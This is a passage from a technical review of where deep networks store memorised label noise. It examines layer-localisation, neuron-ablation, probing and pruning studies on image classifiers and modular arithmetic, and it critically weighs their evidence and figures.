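| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.8% |

After one epoch the network was wrong on almost everything, so it matched more false labels than true ones without having learned any of them. In modular arithmetic, accidental matches would account for less than 1% of the false answers, so they can't explain the effect there.

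Batch size may be one reason the image and arithmetic results differ. Liu and Lu argue that small batches weaken the effect, because a step that helps the false labels in one batch rarely helps those in the next. But a network trained on full batches doesn't always learn false labels first. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, proved that a two-layer network trained this way first fits all the true labels and gives the true answer on every falsely labelled example, and only later memorises false labels. In their data, all the examples of a class share a simple signal.

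The more important difference seems to be whether correctly labelled examples share something the network can use from the start of training. Two pictures of a 3 look alike, so they change the weights in similar ways from the first step. Kaltampanidis, Pechenizkiy and Pinson, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Label-Noise Memorization in ReLU MLPs*, report that false labels at first slow the growth of the first-layer weights but barely change their direction. In addition modulo 113, 3 + 5 and 50 + 71 have the same answer but no input in common. Until the network finds the periodic solution, it has to memorise true answers in much the same way as false ones, and test accuracy rises only later, as in grokking. Liu and Lu's early curves therefore compare memorising true answers with memorising false ones, whereas Arpit and colleagues compared learning a pattern with memorising exceptions to it.

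Ordinary addition is like images in this respect, because the first digit of a sum depends mostly on the first digits of the numbers. In *Reason to Rote*, small transformers learned four-digit addition with 5% false answers. By step 4,000 they gave the true answer to nearly all the falsely labelled training examples, and they began returning the false answers only after step 5,000. One neuron that changed was normally active for sums between 7,000 and 9,000, among others. The training data labelled 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. On that example, the neuron's activation fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards. Its activity on other sums kept the same broad pattern, so deleting the neuron would remove part of the rule along with the exception.

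## Which layers and neurons of an image classifier memorise false labels?

Image recognition has no known exact solution like the cosine waves used for modular addition, so studies of image classifiers rely on indirect evidence. They look for the layer where the network starts to represent a falsely labelled picture like pictures of its false class, or for the weights and neurons whose removal makes the network stop predicting the false label. The earlier studies suggested that memorisation happens in the last few layers.

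### The case for the last layers

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured how many layers a network needs before its prediction stops changing. For each picture, they found the 30 training pictures with the most similar activations at each layer and took a vote among their training labels. The picture's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote matches the network's final prediction. Prediction depth was low for typical pictures of a class and high for mislabelled or confusing ones.

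They then randomised 40% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and trained a VGG16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. In the early layers, the vote assigned many of the falsely labelled pictures to their true class, but in later layers it shifted towards the false labels. True classes also came before false labels over the course of training, in line with Arpit and colleagues' results. Mislabelled pictures in ordinary datasets also tended to have two different depths. The network usually settled on a class within a few layers when the researchers left such a picture out of the training set, but reached the given label only in the last layers when they included it.

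Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, reached a similar view with a different method. They shuffled some of the labels in CIFAR-100 and trained a VGG-16 for up to 1,000 epochs without weight decay. For each layer, they measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the activations of different classes. They measured the mislabelled pictures twice, grouped first by true label and then by false label. In the early layers of the trained network, these pictures still clustered by true label. In the late convolutional layers, they abruptly switched to clustering by false label.

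Stephenson and colleagues tested this with layer rewinding, which resets one layer to its weights from earlier in training and leaves the other layers unchanged. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer undid most of the harm to test accuracy, bringing it back to more than 90% of its peak during training, even though the three fully connected layers that follow kept their final weights.

Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) report the sharpest division between layers in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*. They gave every picture in CIFAR-10 a random label but trained with data augmentation, which alters each picture afresh at every step, using changes such as cropping, flipping, changing colours and blending two pictures together. Their network was a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that carry activations past each block of layers. A small fully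 connected network, the projector, turned the ResNet's features into the output.

To test the features of the ResNet18, they took a nearest-neighbour vote using true labels. It was right on 76.2% of the test pictures, compared with 40.6% before training and 12.4% after training without augmentation. In the projector, the vote matched the random training labels instead, and it fell to chance on the true ones. (Without augmentation but with only partly false labels, Ketha and Ramaswamy also found that true labels are recoverable from inside networks that have memorised false ones.)

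Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute the split to the network's limited capacity. The network has to give every version of a picture the same random label, but it lacks the capacity to memorise the versions one by one, so it must learn features they share. Such features also help tell cats from trucks. The last layers then need to attach only one random label to each picture.

Without augmentation, memorisation reached earlier layers. The vote after the first of the ResNet's four stages still scored 34.3%, close to the 36.9% before training, but the vote after the fourth scored 14.9%, down from 36.2%. So the training method affects which layers memorise. Since the labels in this experiment followed no rule, the useful features came from the augmentation. The experiment doesn't show how a network trained on both true and false labels divides its layers between them.

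Using nearest neighbours can also place memorisation in too late a layer. The vote changes only when the false label dominates the activations of a whole layer, which may be long after the network has first singled the picture out. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons, and the activations of two typical cats differ by about 1 in each. If two neurons respond unusually to a falsely labelled cat, so that they differ by 3 instead, its distance from another cat grows by only about 1.6%, and its nearest neighbours would still be cats. But a later layer with large weights on those two neurons could use them to produce the false label. The vote would then point to the later layer, although the network needs both layers to produce that label.

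### Resetting one layer at a time

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) argue against the late-layer view. They made 10% of the training labels wrong in CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They then trained two ResNets, with 9 and 50 layers, and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

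They first added up the gradients of all the falsely labelled examples in each layer and, separately, those of all the clean ones. The totals were about equal in size in every layer, although only a tenth of the labels were false, so each false label contributed about nine times as much as a clean one. The totals also pointed in largely opposite directions.

Both results may have the same cause. If the two groups pull shared weights in opposite directions and the loss falls only slowly, the sum of the two totals is small compared with either one, so the totals must be nearly equal in size and opposite in direction, whatever the noise rate. Even when only 1% of the labels were false, their total was only slightly smaller than that of the other 99%. This is evidence against layers that serve only one group, because such a layer would receive very unequal totals. But it doesn't show how much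 each layer memorises, since the same balance would arise in any layer whose weights both groups use.

Maini and colleagues then rewound one layer at a time, or one block of layers in the larger networks, to its weights from an earlier epoch, and measured accuracy on clean and false training labels separately. During training, accuracy on the false labels had stayed below 20% until epoch 30. If a single layer stored these labels, rewinding it should make accuracy on them fall again. Rewinding most layers, including the last ones, had little effect. The layers that mattered for false labels also mattered for clean ones, and their position varied. In the 50-layer ResNet, the third group of layers was the most important on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST.

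The retraining experiment had a more surprising result. The researchers reset one layer to its random starting weights, froze the others, and trained the reset layer only on clean examples. For most layers, the network went back to giving the false labels, although the new weights had never been fitted to them. For example, if the earlier layers respond to a cat mislabelled "dog" with activations typical of a dog, a new last layer trained only on correctly labelled pictures will still classify the cat as a dog.

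If retraining the reset layer on clean data reproduces the false labels, the other layers must contain enough information to reproduce them, so the reset layer is redundant. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because retraining may have found different weights. For example, while one layer of the MNIST network was being retrained, accuracy on the false labels rose above 70% but ended below 10%. Maini and colleagues count such a layer as redundant, because at least one set of weights learned from clean data reproduced most of the false labels.

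These experiments make it unlikely that the last layer alone stores the false labels, but they give less evidence about whether the last few layers store them together. If three late layers each held enough information to restore what the others had lost, resetting any one of them would have little effect, while resetting all three might remove the false labels completely.

### Exchanging and comparing groups of layers

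Model stitching, which Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) revived, can test larger parts of a network. It joins the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another, freezes both parts, and trains a simple layer between them.

*Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching* (Gupta, Saha and Rai, 2026) compared networks trained on partly false labels ("noisy" networks) with networks trained on clean labels ("clean" networks), across four convolutional architectures and three datasets. Giving a noisy network clean early layers drastically reduced memorisation and improved generalisation. When the layers were clean up to a certain depth, the network generalised about as well as one that had never trained on false labels. A network with noisy early layers and clean late ones couldn't memorise perfectly. Gupta and colleagues conclude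 that late layers dominate memorisation, while early layers are as important as late ones for generalisation.

A simpler reading is that false labels depend on early and late layers that have trained together. The late layers must respond to some peculiarity of the picture, which the early layers must pass on in a form the late layers can use. Clean early layers might encode that peculiarity differently or discard it, and the network would then lose the false label no matter which layers had stored it. The drastic reduction in memorisation therefore doesn't show that the early layers stored the false labels.

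Success in stitching is also hard to interpret, because two parts can work together without representing similar information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu successfully stitched together networks trained on entirely different tasks, including networks trained on clusters of random noise with networks trained on MNIST or ImageNet.

Fang and Kim (2026), in *Decoupling Generalizability and Membership Privacy Risks in Neural Networks*, looked for a different kind of memorisation and used no false labels. Networks often respond differently to pictures they have trained on, and an attacker can use these differences to work out whether a particular picture was in the training set. To find where the differences arise, Fang and Kim trained one network on a full dataset and another on half of it. They then gave both networks the same picture and measured the distance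 between their activations at each layer,

distance = √(Σ(p_i − q_i)²/d),

where p and q are the two lists of activations and d is their length. If training on a picture makes no difference to how a layer responds to it, the distances should have the same distribution for pictures that both networks trained on and for pictures that only one of them did.

In a 152-layer ResNet, the two distributions matched in the first three of the four stages and differed in the last. In other architectures, the difference sometimes appeared earlier. It tended to begin where additional layers stopped contributing much to test accuracy. Fang and Kim conclude that generalisation and privacy risk lie in different regions of a network.

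Their attempt to remove the risk suggests a less complete separation. They retrained the late layers of a ResNet18 with a method that makes training pictures harder to identify, and test accuracy fell from 54.6% to 49.6%. It fell further, to 46.2%, when they trained the whole network with this method. Leaving the early layers alone therefore helped, but the late layers had also been contributing to generalisation. Retraining several late layers protected the training pictures, but retraining only the last layer gave little protection. This supports the suspicion that neighbouring layers can be redundant individually but not together.

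### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as locating memorisation. Baldock and colleagues, Stephenson and colleagues, and Fang and Kim looked for the layers where activations change as a whole. Maini and colleagues reset layers to find which ones the network needs. A false label could depend on small signals that begin in early layers, grow through the middle ones and dominate only near the output. Measures of whole layers would then place memorisation near the output, while resetting would show that the label depends on several layers or on none in particular.

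The two rewinding experiments also measured different outcomes. Stephenson and colleagues reported that test accuracy recovered, while Maini and colleagues reported that the false labels mostly survived. A late layer could cause much of the noise's effect on new pictures without being necessary for remembering the false labels. Other details of Stephenson and colleagues' experiment fit the view that memorisation is spread across layers. The early layers' weights took longer to settle than the late layers' weights, although the early layers kept clustering the pictures by true label. Test accuracy also recovered while the final three layers kept their weights, so those layers couldn't have caused most of the harm by themselves.

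Training conditions differed too. Stephenson and colleagues shuffled half of the labels in the runs for which they show learning curves, and they trained for up to 1,000 epochs. Maini and colleagues mainly used 10% false labels and trained for 50 epochs. The shortcuts in a ResNet, which a VGG network lacks, may also make a single layer easier to replace because activations can bypass it. Shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, though, since Stephenson and colleagues report similar results for a ResNet-18.

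Applying several methods to the same networks would help. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) did this for language classifiers, using four localisation methods on models trained for 12 tasks with some false labels. The methods didn't always agree. Overall, the layers gradually shifted falsely labelled examples towards their new class, and deeper layers mattered more on tasks where the models generalised better. So different methods can give conflicting answers even for one network, but the location of memorisation also seems to vary with the task.

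The evidence partly supports the view that image classifiers memorise false labels in their late layers. False labels usually become visible in the activations of late layers, but the network may depend on earlier layers to produce them. No study has shown that the late layers store only the noise.

### Five neurons for a false label, sixteen for a true one

Maini and colleagues next looked for individual neurons, treating each channel of a convolutional network as one neuron. A channel applies the same weights at every position in the picture. For each training picture, they used gradients to find the neuron whose removal would most increase the loss on that picture without increasing it much on other pictures. They set that neuron's activation to zero and repeated the search until the prediction changed. To keep the result from depending on tiny quirks of the input, they averaged the predictions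 over several copies of the picture with random noise added.

Maini and colleagues did this for 1,000 clean and 1,000 falsely labelled CIFAR-10 pictures in the 9-layer ResNet. On average, the prediction changed after 5.1 removals for a falsely labelled picture and 15.7 for a clean one. For more than 90% of the falsely labelled pictures, it changed after fewer than ten removals. They conclude that memorisation is confined to a few neurons scattered across the layers.

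The conclusion doesn't follow from the counts, because false labels may be easier to change. Suppose the network stores nothing in special neurons, and removing each neuron reduces the predicted label's lead over the second-highest label by 0.5. A false label with a lead of 2.5 would change after five removals, and a clean label with a lead of 8 after sixteen. These counts would look much like the real ones, even though each neuron contributed equally to both predictions.

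There is good reason to expect such a difference. Theunissen and colleagues found that false labels have small margins. Baldock and colleagues found that test pictures whose predictions settled in later layers had smaller margins, with a correlation of −0.70 between prediction depth and the top score's lead. A clean label may also have more redundant support, since many features of a typical cat point to "cat", and the network has to outweigh those features to fit a false label.

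The other findings don't rule this out. Removing the critical neurons for a falsely labelled picture left accuracy on the rest of the training data about ten percentage points higher than removing those for a clean one, but it also meant removing only a third as many neurons. The critical neurons for both kinds of picture lay in similar layers. The number of removals needed identified false labels about as well as two measures unrelated to location. A falsely labelled picture needed fewer removals than a clean one in about 89% of random pairs, and the corresponding figures were 87% for how late the network learned a picture and 93% for how quickly it forgot it. All three measures could reflect how fragile a label is.

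A better comparison would match each false label with a clean one that has the same margin. If the false label still needed fewer removals, fragility would be a less likely explanation. It would also help to know whether removing the five neurons for one false label leaves the other false labels intact. If all the false labels are lost together, those neurons are not specific to a single example.

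*Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) reports that, in image networks trained without labels, the units with the highest memorisation scores were associated with the most strongly memorised, atypical pictures. But the parts of a network that memorise may also help it generalise. In *Learnability and Privacy Vulnerability Are Entangled in a Few Critical Weights* (2026), Fang and Kim found that only a very small number of weights create the privacy risk, and that the neurons involved also contribute to generalisation, so they reset and retrained those weights instead of deleting the neurons.

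### Reserving neurons for memorisation

Maini and colleagues also built a network in which separate neurons do hold the noise. Their method, example-tied dropout, divides the neurons of each layer into two groups before training. One group, the shared neurons, is active for every picture. Each picture also has a few assigned neurons from the other group, which are active in training only when the network processes that picture. After training, the researchers switch off all the assigned neurons.

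The method gives gradient descent an easy way to fit a false label. Changing the shared neurons to fit one mislabelled cat would disturb the predictions for other cats, whose gradients would oppose the change. Gradient descent can instead change the neurons assigned to the mislabelled cat, which affects few other pictures. The pattern of active neurons also identifies the picture, so the network doesn't have to recognise it from its pixels.

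The table shows accuracy before and after switching off the assigned neurons, with 10% false labels. The last column is an estimate of how many false labels the shared neurons would match by chance if they had memorised none. It assumes that they have the same error rate on the mislabelled pictures as on the test set and that one error in nine matches the false label.

| Dataset | Clean training labels | False training labels | Test set | False labels matched by accident |
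|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% | 1.9% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% | 0.1% |
| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% | 1.2% |

The shared neurons gave barely more false labels than this estimate, and far fewer than the 10% expected from a network that was merely damaged. This is very close to what the hypothesis predicts for a generalising component. The component can also be small. When only 10% of the neurons were shared, they classified 84.2% of the clean CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly and matched 2.9% of the false labels. With 60% shared, these figures rose to 93.0% and 4.9%, so a larger shared group memorised slightly more.

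Maini and colleagues compared this with an ordinary sparse network with 40% of the usual parameters. The sparse network fitted 99.8% of the false labels and all of the clean ones. A network with standard dropout fitted 99.5% of the false labels. The shared neurons probably had enough capacity to memorise the noise too, but did not, because the assigned neurons offered an easier way to fit it.

The experiment therefore shows that a network can keep the rule and the noise in separate neurons and still fit nearly all its training labels, but not that ordinary training produces this separation. An ordinary network has no neurons that switch on for one particular picture, and the sparse network shows that gradient descent readily uses shared neurons to fit false labels when no others are available. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which applies a similar design to language models, starts from the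 premise that standard training entangles memorisation with generalisation.

Switching off the assigned neurons also reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean training labels by about nine percentage points. Most of the affected pictures were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset. Feldman and Zhang found the same mixture among highly memorised examples, so the assigned neurons held some correct information about rare cases. Test accuracy still rose by 3.4 points, so the benefit of removing the noise must have outweighed the harm from losing the rare cases. The net effect might be different with fewer false labels.

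## Does a network that has memorised false labels still hold the right answers?

Ordinary training reserves no neurons for false labels, and a network that memorises them usually gets much worse at classifying new pictures. One fully connected network that Ketha and Ramaswamy trained on MNIST had a test accuracy of 98% with true labels, but only 32% when they redrew 80% of the training labels at random. They considered two explanations. Fitting the false labels might change every layer so much that the right answers can no longer be recovered. Alternatively, some layers might keep the necessary information while the output layer uses it badly. In that case a probe, a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations, should classify new pictures more accurately than the network does. They call this hidden ability latent generalisation.

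### A probe that compares angles

Their probe, the minimum-angle subspace classifier, works on one layer at a time and leaves the network unchanged.

1. Run every training picture through the network and group the layer's activations by training label, false labels included.
2. Add the negative of each list of activations, so that every group is centred on zero.
3. For each group, find the principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which its points vary most. Keep enough of them to cover 99% of the variance. They span the subspace for that class.
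4. Project a new picture's activations onto each subspace, and measure the angle between the activations and each projection.
5. Predict the class with the smallest angle.

For example, a layer might have two neurons, with activations of (3, 1) for cats and (1, 3) for dogs. If a quarter of the labels are false, three of every four pictures labelled "cat" lie at (3, 1) and one lies at (1, 3). The main component of this group, the cat line, is 28° from the first neuron's axis, compared with 18° if all the labels were true. By symmetry, the dog line moves from 72° to 62°. The probe classifies a new picture at (4, 1) as a cat because it is 14° from the cat line and 48° from the dog line. It also classifies a training cat falsely labelled "dog" as a cat, because that picture is 10° from the cat line and 43° from the dog line.

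(The example keeps one component per class, because two would span the whole plane and make every angle zero. Real layers have many more dimensions. Even there, a single component often worked better than the 99% rule.)

### How accurate the probe is

Ketha and Ramaswamy tested fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, small convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They also trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network with about 39 million weights, on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. When they redrew 20% to 80% of the labels, the probe on at least one layer beat the network's output in every case except the ResNet-18 at 20%.

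The table shows test accuracies with 80% of the labels redrawn. The last two columns are for each network's most accurate layer.

| Network and dataset | Output, trained on true labels | Output, 80% redrawn | Probe fitted to corrupted labels | Probe fitted to true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97.9% | 32.1% | 83.4% | 95.8% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 90.7% | 25.6% | 73.9% | 79.9% |
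| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 75.0% | 18.3% | 29.3% | 43.7% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 43.9% | 65.8% |

The gains highlighted in the paper are relative improvements, not percentage points. The 159.93% gain for the fully connected network on MNIST is a rise in accuracy from 32.1% to 83.4%, or 51.3 points. The 45% gain for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 is only 1.5 points. Ketha and Ramaswamy also chose the best layer by its test accuracy, so gains as small as the 0.1 points on Tiny ImageNet are weak evidence of improvement.

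Recovering the true labels of mislabelled training pictures is a separate task from classifying new pictures. With 40% of the labels redrawn, a probe on the 512-neuron layer of the MNIST network gave the true label for over 90% of the training pictures. Repeating the supplied labels would have scored 64%, so the probe corrected most of the false ones. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the figure was about 60%, no better than repeating the supplied labels. Even on MNIST, with 80% of the labels redrawn, the fully connected network's best layer gave the true label for only 8% of the falsely labelled training pictures.

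The probe may partly explain this result, because it can memorise too. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the subspace for a class of 500 pictures can pass close to every one of them. When Ketha and Ramaswamy fitted the AlexNet probe to the true labels, it was right on 95% of the falsely labelled training pictures but only 15% of the test pictures.

### What the probe achieves without training

A probe that averages over many examples removes much of the label noise by itself. Let μ_c be the average activation of the pictures that truly belong to class c, and let m be the average over all pictures. If the experimenter redraws a fraction p of the labels and the classes are equally common, the pictures labelled c have an average activation of

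(1 − p)μ_c + p m.

The second term is the same for every class, so the difference between two groups' averages is (1 − p)(μ_c − μ_d). With 80% of the labels redrawn, the averages are a fifth as far apart but differ in the same direction. MNIST has about 6,000 pictures per class, so the random variation in each average is about 1.3% of the variation between pictures. The same formula holds for the averages of squares and products that determine the principal components.

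None of this requires a trained network. The formula holds exactly for raw pixels, but in a trained network the false labels have also shifted the activations of the training pictures. A simple probe that compares class averages did about as well as the minimum-angle classifier overall, and usually better on the convolutional networks.

Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore ran two controls. In the first, the probe was often more accurate on later layers than on the raw input, so the networks had made the classes easier to separate. In the second, they applied the probe to untrained networks with random weights. Except at low noise, it still beat the trained network's output, so beating that output isn't by itself evidence that training preserved anything.

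The better comparison is between the same probe on trained and untrained networks. The probe usually did better on at least one layer of the trained network. One of the exceptions was the fully connected MNIST network with 80% of the labels redrawn, the source of the 159.93% figure, where the probe did better on the untrained network.

Fitting the probe to true labels gives more consistent results, with at least one layer of every trained network beating its untrained counterpart. But this probe learns the classes from labels the experimenter supplies. It scored 95% on MNIST even when the network had trained on completely random labels, so the network had kept the digits distinguishable without learning the correct label for each.

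### Editing the last layer

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, tracked the probe's accuracy during training. In most networks, it rose together with test accuracy and peaked early. Both then fell as the network memorised false labels, but on the best layers the probe's accuracy fell less and levelled off higher. In the ResNet-18, by contrast, the probe did best on the earliest layers. At high noise, it was more accurate there before training than the network's output ever became, and on the first of these layers its accuracy hardly changed during training.

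They also proved that the minimum-angle classifier is not linear. It chooses the class with the largest sum of squared projections, (x·p₁)² + (x·p₂)² + …, where x is the list of activations and the p's are the class's components. They built a linear version because later layers might be unable to use information that only a quadratic formula can extract. This version keeps one component per class, flips the component's sign if necessary so that the class's training examples have a positive average projection onto it, and chooses the class with the largest projection.

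The linear probe was often more accurate than the quadratic one, especially at high noise, though much less accurate on the ResNet-18's early layers. It beat the untrained baseline in all but one case, AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 80% noise. This is better evidence than the original results gave that training on noisy labels had added useful information.

A standard linear probe, trained by gradient descent to fit the corrupted labels, usually did worse. In most networks, its accuracy on at least one layer fell along with the network's own. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that trying to fit the corrupted labels harms the probe, which agrees with the averaging argument.

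The linear probe also let them repair networks without further training. They replaced the weights into the output layer with the probe's class vectors for the last hidden layer, and set the biases to zero. The network's new score for class c is v_c·x, where v_c is the probe's vector for that class and x is the last hidden layer's activations, so the network makes the same predictions as the probe. In most networks, test accuracy rose. In the examples they show, accuracy on the supplied training labels settled near the share that were true, as we would expect from a network that follows the rule and no longer reproduces the false labels. The ResNet-18 was again an exception. The edit made it worse at low noise, because no probe on its later layers was more accurate than the network's own output.

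When Ketha and Ramaswamy repaired networks by editing them at epoch 40 and then continued training on the corrupted labels, test accuracy usually fell again, though in most cases not as far as it did without the edit. Each result comes from a single run.

Any linear probe on the last hidden layer can serve as an output layer, so the successful transfer follows from algebra. The finding is that such an accurate probe exists. The rule and the noise therefore lie along partly separable directions in the activations, as they did when Liu and Lu kept one frequency per neuron. But the edited network keeps every neuron in the last hidden layer, and each class vector combines all of them. The probe would work equally well if every neuron carried some of both, so showing that the rule and the noise occupy separate subnetworks would need a further experiment.

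### How much harm reaches the internal layers

Judging by the table of accuracies, both of Ketha and Ramaswamy's explanations seem partly right. On MNIST, the probe fitted to true labels comes within about two points of a network trained on true labels, so nearly all the harm is in the output. On CIFAR-10, the probe reaches only 43.7% on the convolutional network's best layer, compared with 75.0% for the network trained on true labels. When applied to networks trained on true labels, the probe usually matches their output accuracy, so a weak probe is unlikely to explain the 31-point gap. With most labels false, the network must have lost useful features or never learned them.

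Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared layers without fitting a classifier. For each test picture, they found the nearest neighbour in one set of activations, A, then ranked that neighbour by its distance from the picture in another set, B. The information imbalance from A to B is the average rank multiplied by 2/N, where N is the number of pictures. It is near 0 if A's nearest neighbours are also close in B, and near 1 if the two sets are unrelated.

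They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. As the networks became wider, the imbalance between hidden layers trained with true labels and those trained with moderately noisy labels fell towards zero. The imbalance between the last hidden layer and the output scores stayed well above zero when labels were noisy, so information loss occurred mostly at the output. This supports the second explanation for very wide networks.

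In the MNIST networks, the features learned from true labels also became equivalent to random, untrained features as the network and the dataset grew. Very wide layers may agree with each other because random features are already good enough for the task, so their agreement doesn't show that the hidden layers had learned a rule and protected it from the noise. When the networks were trained on completely random labels, a classifier fitted to the true labels did worse with the resulting features than with random ones. That disagrees with Ketha and Ramaswamy's control, but they could choose the best of several layers, whereas these networks had only one.

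*Measuring Memory and Generalization as Separable Geometric Channels* (Zhang, Liu and Wang, 2026) locates the harm from memorising false labels in the features of ResNets. Its framework, Topo², uses persistent homology, a method for counting loops in a cloud of points, and counts loops within classes separately from loops that connect different classes. The cross-class count rose as a network memorised more false labels. The within-class count is harder to interpret, because random noise gave about the same value as trained networks, and the count ranged from 16 to 26 across runs that differed only in how often the researchers evaluated the network. The two counts therefore don't separately measure memorisation and generalisation.

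Their training experiments are more informative. A network trained on SVHN reproduced 99.9% of its false labels and had a validation accuracy of 63%. After further training on clean examples alone, it reproduced 11% of the false labels and its accuracy rose to 92%. The further training largely reversed the memorisation, but it could change every weight and required knowing which labels were false. The researchers also exchanged output layers between networks, and attributed all of the accuracy lost through memorising to changes in the features. If that is right, editing only the last layer can't repair such a network, which is consistent with the edit's failure on the ResNet-18.

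### Measuring and penalising memorised information

The probes so far test for the rule, but Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, test for information about individual training pictures. They give each picture a second, random label and train an extra output layer, or head, to predict it from the network's activations. Training the head doesn't affect the rest of the network. Since the random labels follow no pattern, the head can succeed only if the activations distinguish individual pictures.

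In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with the ordinary labels, the linear head predicted about 70% of the random labels by the end of training. It predicted hardly any from the untrained network or the first layer, and its accuracy increased with depth. The first layer contains plenty of detail about each picture, so a low score means that a linear head can't use the information, not that it is absent. The score also depends on the size of the head.

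A high score doesn't mean that the network's predictions depend on what it has stored. Baygorrea and Gomes also point out that a network's predictions can reveal every false label even if the network returns none of them. For example, a network could always answer with the class after the training label.

Becker and colleagues then added a penalty that trains the network to make the random labels unpredictable. This raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100 and did not improve it on smaller portions of ImageNet. The researchers suggest that memorising individual pictures helps when a dataset has too few examples of each kind, in line with Feldman's argument about rare cases. In a version of ImageNet with classes of very unequal size, the network trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training pictures.

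With 10% label noise in ImageNet, the penalty reduced accuracy on the falsely labelled training pictures while accuracy on the others stayed high, and test accuracy improved. Unlike the training experiments on SVHN, this didn't require knowing which labels were false.

The penalty also changed where the network stored the information. When Becker and colleagues applied it only to the last of the transformer's 12 layers, the random labels became harder to predict from that layer but easier to predict from layers 2 to 6. Applying it to all 12 layers suppressed memorisation at the end of each layer, but test accuracy no longer improved, and extra heads still detected some memorised information inside the last four layers. So a layer that holds little information about individual examples in one training run may hold much more in another, even with the same architecture.

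## Can pruning remove the memorised noise and keep the rule?

Pruning tests whether different weights hold the rule and the noise, and does so more directly than Ketha and Ramaswamy's edit to the output layer. If a small subnetwork holds the rule and the other weights hold the noise, deleting those other weights should make the network stop returning false labels before it gets worse at classifying new examples. Test accuracy should even rise at first, because the noise was causing errors.

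### Which weights should go first?

The usual method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. This works in the linear regression with 10,000 weak features because the signal weight (about 0.99) is far larger than the weights that store the errors (around 0.05), so pruning removes the weak features first and leaves the rule.

After a random rotation of the inputs, however, every weight contains a little of both the rule and the stored errors. Deleting the smaller half of the weights then weakens the rule and every stored error equally, by about 7%. So magnitude pruning can separate the rule from the errors only if training has concentrated the rule in individual weights.

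Pruning could also remove memorised false labels first because they are fragile, but Doshi and colleagues pruned in both orders and showed that fragility wasn't the whole explanation in modular addition. Most work on image classifiers differs more fundamentally, because researchers retrain the network after pruning it.

### What a lottery ticket is

Much of this work builds on *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* by Frankle and Carbin (2019). Their procedure has four steps.

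1. Save the network's random starting weights, then train it.
2. Remove a share of the weights, starting with the smallest.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values. This is called rewinding, and later versions rewind to a point early in training.
4. Train the smaller network, and repeat from step 2 until few enough weights remain.

If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, about 11% are left after ten rounds and about 1% after twenty.

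The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can reach about the same accuracy as the full network when trained alone from its original starting weights, but does much worse when trained from new random ones. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is about which subnetworks can learn, not where a trained network stores what it has learned. Rewinding the surviving weights to their initial values erases what they learned, so a ticket begins its second training run with neither the rule nor the noise. If the labels are still noisy, the ticket can memorise them again, since Maini and colleagues found that even sparse networks can fit false labels. A network could therefore contain a winning ticket even if every trained weight served both the rule and the noise.

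### Pruning can make overfitting worse

He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, applied this procedure to networks trained on noisy labels. Their main experiments used a fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons on MNIST, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They shuffled 20%, 40% or 80% of the training labels. On the ten-class datasets, about a tenth of the shuffled labels stayed correct, so the noise rates were about 18%, 36% and 72%. In each round, they removed 20% of the remaining weights, then rewound and retrained the network.

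As they removed more weights, test accuracy fell, recovered and fell again. They call this sparse double descent and divide it into four phases.

| Phase | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Close to the full network's | Close to the full network's |
| Critical | Still high, then starts to drop | Falls, then starts to recover |
| Sweet | Lower | Rises to a peak |
| Collapsed | Drops sharply | Drops sharply |

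The sweet phase generally began only after pruning had removed more than 90% of the weights. With more false labels, the critical phase came earlier and the sweet phase later. The same pattern appeared in a VGG-16 and in a ResNet-101 trained on Tiny ImageNet, but not in networks trained without label noise.

The first fall in test accuracy does not fit the simple prediction. The networks got worse at classifying new pictures while still fitting their training labels. If the smallest weights held the noise, removing them should have reduced memorisation and left test accuracy the same or better.

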